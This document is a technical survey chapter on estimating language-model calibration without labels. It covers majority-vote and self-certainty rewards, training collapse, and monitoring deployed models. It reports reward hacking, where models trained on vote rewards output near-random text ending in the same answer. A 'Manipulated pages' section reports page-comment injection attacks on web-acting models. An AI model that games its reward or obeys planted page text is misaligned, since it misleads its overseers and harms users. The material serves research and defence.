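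A model may also recognise that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. On TriviaQA, the first token of the correct answer was among the model's five most likely tokens in 46% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 56% of Qwen3-8B's. On PopQA, the shares were 21% and 28%. For many obscure questions, the model probably never learned the answer, so there may be no hidden correct answer to recover.

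The best label-free signal in Huang and colleagues' comparison was the entropy of the final layer's token probabilities. Its AUROC on confident answers was 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen3-8B, much better than self-consistency but only slightly better than the confidence score (0.661 and 0.723). Discarding the most uncertain fifth of Mistral-7B's confident answers raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7%.

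In reasoning models, even probes trained with labels may add little to what a reader could learn from the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict whether a solution to a hard mathematics problem was correct. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both sizes. A classifier using only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

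The probe was well calibrated overall but missed many of the errors. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the 8B model's failed solutions from different points to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In some failures, the model could solve the problem before a particular step but not after it. The probe gave 81% of these failures at least an even chance of being correct, compared with 47% of those in which the model could still have recovered at every point tested.

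## Training that rewards agreement or confidence

Developers can measure the agreement among a model's answers, or its confidence in them, without an answer key, so they can also use either measure as a reward. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to give its most common answer more often or to become more certain. Accuracy often improves at first. But neither reward depends on the correct answer, so training can keep increasing the reward after accuracy has begun to fall.

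### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the same unlabelled questions that it will be tested on. Each round has four steps:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Each response gets a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
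4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm such as GRPO makes the rewarded responses more likely.

Suppose a model names Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan in 60% of its samples and Regina in 40%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the most that one update can change these shares. If $p$ is the share of the most common answer and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model, the new share is at most

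$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

The update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If this factor is 2 and Saskatoon wins every vote, the shares change as follows:

| Updates | Saskatoon | Regina | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 0.86 |
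| 5 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |

Real updates move in the same direction, but less far. If Regina had started with 60% of the answers, agreement would have risen by the same amounts and accuracy would have reached 98%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the share of the most likely answer approaches 100% whether or not it is right.

Drawing more samples only makes the wrong label more stable. Saskatoon would win about 80% of 17-sample votes and 95% of 65-sample votes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this error from the chance variation that more samples remove. They point out that a wrong answer with a large majority looks highly reliable, and that identifying it generally requires outside supervision.

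### Rewarding certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use no votes. Their method, Intuitor, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. For a response of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ possible tokens, it is

$$-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w}\ln\bigl(V\,p(w \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\bigr)$$

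If only two tokens were possible, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.02, and 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.51. The score at each position doesn't depend on which token is correct or which one the model writes there. The model writes seven solutions to each problem, and GRPO makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely.

Zhao and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with different rewards. LiveCodeBench, in the last column, tests programming.

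| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Matching the correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Matching the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Both label-free rewards worked nearly as well as training with correct answers in mathematics, and self-certainty did better in programming. *No Free Lunch* (2025) also found that such rewards helped base models early in training but barely improved instruction-tuned models.

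### When accuracy really improves

Zuo and colleagues used majority-vote rewards to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model's average score across three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly. After training, a single answer was more accurate on average than the majority vote among 64 answers from the original model.

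The reward favours the right answer to a question only if that is the model's most common answer. With two possible answers, the model must give the right one in more than half of its samples. Training on a set of questions is therefore most likely to work when the most common answer is usually right. He et al. trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for high token probabilities. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of its first answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

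Yet on AIME 2024, the majority was right on only 37% of problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain the improvement by noting that 92% of the rewards were still correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the wrong majority and correctly received a reward of 0. The 92% figure somewhat overstates the quality of the rewards, because when the majority is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. In the Saskatchewan example, where there are only two answers, every reward is incorrect.

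*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a stronger explanation. Each update combines the effects of many questions. Wrong votes on different questions tend to push the model in unrelated directions, so their effects cancel out, while the effects of correct rewards partly share a direction and add up. In five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, with a cosine of 1 within the margin of error. Randomly reversing 20% of the correct rewards didn't change the direction, but reversing the same share according to response length lowered the cosine to 0.29. For self-certainty, the cosine was 0.90, or 0.97 after correcting for length.

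The effect extended to questions outside the training data. Of 66 hard problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 updates, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Majority-vote rewards can therefore improve a model even when the majority is wrong on some questions, but not when many questions share a misconception. Voting accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, compared with 84.5% when the rewards were based on correct answers.

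### Rising agreement and falling accuracy

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer, again with majority-vote rewards. Accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked at about double the starting model's. When the model was trained on DAPO, the hardest of three training sets (about 17,400 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while a model trained with correct answers kept improving slowly.

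Agreement jumped when the model collapsed. The model had started answering nearly every question with almost random text followed by the same final answer, which earns the maximum reward. Its divergence from the starting model also rose sharply at that point, so comparing the two would have given a warning without labels. Counting how many different questions received the same answer would also have given one.

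Other failures are less obvious. He et al. compared five label-free rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, and rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text. Accuracy declined more gradually with majority votes and self-certainty. Even the most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 updates.

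Small training sets avoided it. Over 600 updates, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but not with 512 or more. In one run on 32 problems, agreement approached 100% and the rewards for correct answers stayed high. For another run, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. Agreement again rose towards its maximum, but after 100 updates none of the majority answers was right. Agreement looked much the same in both runs, although accuracy on the training problems was completely different. (Accuracy on other competition problems improved even in the second run.)

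He et al. suggest using the number of updates before collapse to predict which base models will benefit from reinforcement learning, and say this requires no labels. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match those based on the correct answers, which requires labels to check.

Shafayat and colleagues found two label-free ways to make training more stable. One was to take all the votes from the starting model and keep them fixed. The other was to train only on the one-third of problems with the largest initial majorities, which delayed the collapse considerably.

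### Self-training and EpiCaR

Self-training with an answer key can also make a model's confidence less reliable. In STaR, a model writes solutions, a program keeps those that reach the correct answer, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them before repeating the process. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EpiCaR* that this harms calibration because the model never learns from its failed solutions what a mistake looks like.

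Their remedy adds a second task, in which the model sees its own right and wrong solutions and learns to answer "yes" or "no" when asked if each is correct. Its confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems, after three rounds of training. Each cell gives ECE followed by AUROC.

| Model | Before | STaR | EpiCaR |
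|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841, 0.525 | 0.838, 0.491 | 0.871, 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376, 0.555 | 0.382, 0.562 | 0.108, 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496, 0.544 | 0.494, 0.570 | 0.415, 0.595 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.101, 0.408 | 0.124, 0.430 | 0.297, 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.093, 0.676 | 0.273, 0.765 | 0.137, 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.196, 0.727 | 0.179, 0.710 | 0.131, 0.797 |

After STaR training, ECE rose in only three of the six models, and by a large amount only in Qwen3-4B. AUROC fell in two. These figures don't support Yeom and colleagues' claim that STaR consistently harms calibration.

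The evidence for the remedy is better. EpiCaR had a higher AUROC than STaR in all six models and a lower ECE in four. The largest drop in ECE, in Llama-3-3B, is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because that model solved only 8.6% of the problems and could become well calibrated by reporting low confidence every time. Its AUROC stayed close to chance. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, EpiCaR again had a higher AUROC than STaR in all six models, but it had a higher ECE in four.

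EpiCaR requires correctness labels for its training solutions. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, 2026) avoids the need for labels by using a frozen copy of the model to rate whether each answer is true. Training then moves the model's stated confidence towards that rating. Unlike a majority vote, the frozen copy's ratings don't shift during training, so training can't reinforce the model's growing certainty. ECE fell by 56% to 78% in four small models.

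### When a signal stops being evidence

Training that rewards agreement can increase agreement on wrong answers as well as right ones. If half of all answers are right, and 98% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones end up with high agreement, an answer with high agreement has only a 51% chance of being correct.

Wilson and colleagues measured a milder form of this damage while accuracy was still improving. At the start of training, the share of samples that matched the majority answer exceeded accuracy by 9 percentage points. This gap grew to 15 points with majority-vote rewards but stayed at 9 or 10 when training rewarded correct answers. Agreement rose at nearly the same rate in both runs, so the rise alone wasn't enough to tell which model had become more overconfident.

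Once developers train a model on a signal, that signal and any closely correlated with it are no longer independent evidence that the training worked. They may still rank answers fairly well, but confirming this requires labels. After training on majority votes, this applies to self-consistency, semantic entropy and any accuracy estimate based on how often two samples disagree. After training on self-certainty, it applies to token probabilities. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between responses to make the gains last longer, but the reward still comes entirely from the model's own probabilities.

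Better rewards can also leave developers with fewer independent checks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) bases its rewards on reworded versions of each question. Voting accuracy stayed stable in three models, whereas ordinary majority-vote training made it drop sharply. But a developer who trains this way can't treat consistent answers to paraphrases as independent confirmation. After training with Hedna's method, the model's stated confidence and its true-or-false judgement are likewise no longer separate sources.

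Other signals stay useful as long as training can raise them only by improving the answers. Running a program or checking a calculation comes closest to meeting this condition. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such checks to correct votes that a popular wrong answer would otherwise win. A model's own judgement is easier to exploit. When He and colleagues rewarded a model for solutions to arithmetic puzzles that the model itself judged correct, the accuracy of those rewards dropped after about 200 updates, although it later recovered to above 50%. An outside verifier doesn't change during training, but the model may still learn to make mistakes that the verifier accepts.

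How long a held-out signal stays reliable is much less certain. In seven models trained with settings that speed up collapse, collapse took between 14 and 195 updates, so no fixed number of updates is safe, and a successful check of one checkpoint is little evidence about a later one. Using the signal to choose between checkpoints also makes it less reliable, even if it never enters the reward. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be inflated by 3.7 points on average.

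A few labels are a more dependable safeguard. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 graded problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. The model was then close to its best on all the other test sets. A developer who also wants to measure calibration at that point should grade a fresh set, because the first was already used to choose the checkpoint.

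## Monitoring a deployed model without an answer key

When a deployed model becomes more confident or its answers vary less, training is only one possible cause. The developer may have released a new version, users may be asking different questions, or someone may have manipulated the text that the model reads. Each cause needs a different response, so monitoring has to separate them. A workable routine has four parts:

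1. Save a fixed set of questions, along with the current version's answers and confidence scores.
2. When a new version arrives, have it answer the same questions and compare the results.
3. Between updates, track the same measures on a random sample of live questions, and rerun the saved questions to catch unannounced changes.
4. Grade a small random sample of confident answers at regular intervals, even if no measure has moved.

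### Two versions, the same questions

When this month's live answers differ from last month's, the model, the questions, or both may have changed. In a paired design, the old and new versions answer the same saved questions with the same prompt and sampling settings, so any difference beyond sampling noise must come from the model. Running the old version twice shows how large that noise is.

The comparison can prove that overconfidence has increased, without any labels. Let $\bar c_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{new}}$ be the two versions' average confidences, and $\pi$ the fraction of questions on which their answers differ. As in the comparison with a base model, accuracy can't have risen by more than $\pi$, so average overconfidence must have risen by at least

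$$\bar c_{\text{new}} - \bar c_{\text{old}} - \pi$$

Suppose that average confidence on 1,000 saved questions rises from 0.80 to 0.92 and 50 answers change. Even if all 50 changes are corrections, accuracy has risen by only 5 percentage points, so average overconfidence has risen by at least 7. This bound covers only the change between versions, so unlike the bound for a base model, it doesn't assume that the older version's confidence matches its accuracy. It also can't show whether the change is harmful, since the rise would be an improvement if the old version was underconfident.

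Grading the 50 changed answers gives the exact change in accuracy across all 1,000 questions. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, score a question 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old version is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score over all 1,000 questions is the change in accuracy. If only the old version is right on 30 of the 50 questions and only the new version on 10, accuracy has fallen by 2 points and overconfidence has risen by 14. We would need to grade the other 950 questions only to find out how accurate each version is.

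Saved questions become less representative as users' needs change, and later training may include them. While both versions of the model are available, a developer can also send recent live questions to both. If the live measures have changed but the two versions behave alike on the saved and recent questions, the cause is probably the live questions or the text that comes with them.

### When the judge changes

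A language model judge that grades a sample of live answers can change too, so a drop in scores may reflect a stricter judge rather than worse answers. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Since these answers never change, a lasting shift in their scores has to come from the judge.

The method identified the cause in all 60 runs where the researcher replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and in 110 of 120 runs where a new prompt instructed the judge to score more strictly. The judge has to rescore the fixed answers often enough for the alarm for those answers to go off before the main alarm or soon after it. Otherwise, the method will attribute the change in scores to the product. If both alarms go off close together, the method always attributes the change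 to the judge, so it can miss a real decline in the product that happens at the same time.

At the prices in the study, having the strong judge score 10,000 answers costs about $16. The full monitor costs about $10, because a cheaper judge scores every answer and the strong one scores only a sample.

### Manipulated pages

Calibration can collapse even when neither the model nor the user's question has changed. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that choose an action on a web page and return a probability for it, without writing out any reasoning. The 1,440 tasks required simple calculations from figures on the page, such as checking whether one number was larger than another. In one attack, the page included a comment with a false result labelled as verified.

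| Model | Accuracy, normal → poisoned | Mean confidence, normal → poisoned | ECE, normal → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 95% → 37% | 93% → 83% | 0.02 → 0.47 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96% → 80% | 95% → 86% | 0.02 → 0.07 |
| Luna Decisions | 79% → 34% | 77% → 79% | 0.03 → 0.46 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 94% → 43% | 90% → 89% | 0.03 → 0.47 |

Jev 1.13's accuracy fell by 58 percentage points but its confidence fell by only 10, and Luna Decisions' confidence rose slightly. This attack affected Jev 1.14 much less, but that model's accuracy fell to 27% when the comment instead gave a false meaning for one of the figures.

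These results are for the case where every page is poisoned. If only one page in a hundred were poisoned, Jev 1.13's average confidence would fall by about 0.1 points, which no one would notice. Filtering individual answers by confidence doesn't solve the problem either. On tasks that Jev 1.13 solved with the normal page but failed with the poisoned one, 75% of its wrong choices had a confidence of at least 0.8.

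A more promising monitor could ask each question with and without an instruction to ignore outside information, and flag any answer that changes. That instruction cut the success rate of the two attacks on Jev 1.13 from 62% to 10%. The monitor would also flag many legitimate answers, because some tasks, such as summarising a forum discussion, depend on what other people have written.

Checking a model's answers against those of another model with the same base can help if the second model reasons before answering. On a sample of 48 tasks, Luna Decisions got 29% of the poisoned versions right. GPT-6 Luna, which has the same base model, got 83% right after writing about 30 tokens of reasoning. The average response time rose from about 0.2 to 1.8 seconds, so a developer might run this check only on a sample or on actions that are hard to undo.

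### A probe on unfamiliar material

New kinds of questions can make a monitor unreliable even when the model hasn't changed. The probe in *Have I Seen Enough?* estimates whether a video model has seen the evidence it needs, not whether its answer is correct. On an outside benchmark, the probe's ECE rose to 0.81 and its scores were far too high. It marked 99% of the clips as containing enough evidence, when only 13% did. Its ability to rank the clips was mostly preserved, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.83 for a probe trained on that benchmark.

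Two standard corrections can't fix this. A label-shift correction starts from the share of clips that the probe marks as sufficient, so it would estimate that nearly all clips are sufficient. Temperature scaling can move a score closer to 0.5 but never across it, so every yes-or-no decision would stay the same.

Resetting the threshold with labels for eight videos from the new benchmark raised accuracy from 14% to 86%. But on that benchmark, always answering "not enough evidence" would have been right 87% of the time. On datasets where half the clips were sufficient, as the original threshold assumed, the extra labels made decisions slightly worse. The ranking is therefore the useful part that carried over. A developer could use it to choose which clips to check first, but shouldn't treat the scores as probabilities.

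### What each method needs

The choice of method often depends on access to the model. Someone who uses a commercial model through its provider's interface can usually see only its output text and perhaps its token probabilities. "Closed model" in the table means a model used this way.

| Method | What it needs | Extra computation | Can a user of a closed model run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Token probabilities | None | Only if the provider returns them |
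| Stated confidence | A request for a percentage | A few tokens | Yes |
| Repeated sampling | Usually 5 to 100 answers per question | One full answer per sample | Yes |
| Recalibration by agreement | Token probabilities and two answers to each of a few hundred questions | Almost none after setup | Only if the provider returns token probabilities |
| Altered questions | Several versions of each question, in separate prompts | One answer per version | Yes |
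| Agreement between models | Answers from at least two other models | One answer per model | Yes |
| Verifier reads the answer | A second model's token probabilities | One pass through the second model | Yes, with an open verifier |
| Verifier answers for itself | A second model | One full answer | Yes |
| Base model scores the answer | The base model's token probabilities | One pass through the base model | Not unless the provider releases the base model |
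| Probe | Activations, and usually labels for training | Almost none | No |

Gorbett and Jana estimate that methods in which a model writes new text take 10 to 100 times as much computation per question as having a verifier read an existing answer. A probe takes far less than either. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, running the probe took about a microsecond, compared with 251 milliseconds for the model's own pass over the video.

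A developer can make the compute-heavy methods practical by checking only a sample of live questions. Drawing ten extra answers for 1% of questions adds about 10% to the total compute used for answering. That is enough to track an average, but it can't protect the users who ask the other 99%.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. A detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones.

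| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 1,900 | 2,200 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 7,600 | 7,800 |

Only 14% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 5% of answers chosen at random, although the detector's AUROC of 0.70 is close to the average for cross-model perplexity on MMLU. The detector is useful for deciding which answers people should review, but a system that withheld every flagged answer would lose 1,900 correct ones and still let 200 wrong ones through.

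The label-shift calculation can also turn the flags into an estimate of the overall error rate. If $f$ is the fraction of answers that the detector flags, the error rate is

$$\frac{f - 0.2}{0.6 - 0.2}$$

Here $f$ is 0.22, which gives the correct rate of 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. The correction requires labelled answers to measure how often the detector flags wrong answers and how often it flags correct ones. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to measure these rates and a language model to judge a much larger set, in order to test whether a model meets a required standard.

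Post-training can make those measurements outdated. Suppose it doubles the error rate to 10% and also makes the errors harder to detect, so that the detector catches only 40% of them. The detector now flags 400 wrong answers and 1,800 correct ones, again 2,200 in total, so the formula still gives an error rate of 5%. Avoiding this mistake requires labels for the new version's answers.

### Grading a hundred confident answers

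A small audit can detect damage that leaves every unlabelled measure unchanged. Suppose a developer grades 100 randomly chosen high-confidence answers and raises an alarm if at least 11 are wrong. If 95% of all such answers are correct, this rule gives a false alarm about 1% of the time. If only 80% are correct, the rule misses the problem less than 1% of the time. Post-training produced differences larger than this 15-point gap in three of the five model pairs that Huang and colleagues compared.

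Detecting smaller differences takes many more labels. Distinguishing 95% from 90% accuracy with similar reliability takes about 600. An audit of 100 answers spread over ten subjects has only about ten answers in each, so it could easily miss a decline in one of them, such as chemistry. A subject where mistakes would be especially harmful needs its own audit.

The graders should sample from all confident answers, including those that no detector has flagged. In the example above, 200 of the 500 errors were not flagged, so an audit of flagged answers alone would miss them.

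### Alarms that run continuously

A developer who grades a few answers every day will want to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Running an ordinary statistical test after each new answer doesn't work, because every repeat is another opportunity for a false alarm. When Li ran a test this way on a judge's scores, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the sequences in which nothing had changed.

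Tests based on betting avoid this problem. Start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet that more than 5% of confident answers are wrong. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 4, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.842. If exactly 5% are wrong, the average multiplier is

$$0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 0.842 = 1$$

so the stake has no tendency to grow. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 100 to 1%, however often the developer looks. If 20% of confident answers are wrong, the stake reaches 100 after 30 to 40 graded answers on average.

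*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) developed a continuous alarm that needs at least some correct labels, which may arrive late. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted it to use none after deployment:

1. On labelled data, a second model learns to predict the size of the first model's error on each input.
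2. A search finds a threshold that flags many of the inputs with large errors, with at most 20% of the flags being false.
3. After deployment, a program tracks the fraction of inputs above the threshold.
4. The alarm goes off when that fraction has risen by more than false flags and sampling error could explain.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that false flags don't become more common after deployment. On artificial changes to four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, it detected only 48% of harmful changes, and 2% of its alarms were false.

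These tests used image and tabular data and kept the monitored model fixed. After post-training, missed damage is the more serious problem, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. When errors double but become harder to detect, as in the example with 2,200 flags, the fraction of flagged answers stays the same, so this alarm doesn't go off either. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends continuous alarms for abrupt changes in a deployed model's calibration, but for this kind of damage those alarms need a supply of new labels.

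A similar test can run while a model is working on a task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method in which a verifier scores the output after each step. E-valuator then calculates how much more likely those scores would be in a failed attempt than in a successful one. If it stops the model when this ratio reaches 20, it will stop at most 5% of successful attempts. The 5% limit depends on knowing how the verifier scores successes and failures, which the developer has to learn from labelled attempts.

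### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Labels go further when they correct a cheaper judge instead of replacing it. The method, prediction-powered inference, uses

$$\text{accuracy} \approx J_{\text{all}} + (H - J_{\text{graded}})$$

Here $J_{\text{all}}$ is the fraction of all answers that the judge marks correct. In a small graded sample, $H$ is the fraction that people mark correct, and $J_{\text{graded}}$ is the fraction that the judge marks correct.

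Suppose the judge approves 97% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, people approve 180, and the judge approves the same 180 plus 12 more. The judge's approval rate in the sample is 6 points too high, so the estimated accuracy over all the answers is 91%. The standard error is about 1.7 points. With the human labels alone it would be 2.1 points, and reducing it to 1.7 would take about 320 labels instead of 200. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that a judge no more accurate than the model it checks can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

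In continuous monitoring, adding unlabelled examples has so far made alarms only modestly earlier. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored a small language model by combining one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it raised the alarm at about step 450. In a test on images, the combined method took about 160 steps to react and labels alone took 200, while a method with no labels never raised an alarm.

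*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human labels needed for a desired precision. It recommends keeping experts as the standard where grading involves value judgements, as in mental health.

Zhou and colleagues show that a common strategy, having people grade mainly the answers that the judge is unsure about, can waste labels when comparing two versions of a model. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered a question correctly. The strategy will rarely select that question, so if it does and the judge is wrong, the question counts very heavily in the estimate. A betting test has to keep its stakes small to allow for such surprises, so it gathers evidence slowly even if none occur. In simulations, the strategy needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

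Their alternative is more likely to select a question the further its true result could fall below the judge's prediction. It also has people check some of the changed answers that the judge confidently approves, because mistakes there would otherwise go unnoticed. It needed fewer labels in total than any other method they tested.
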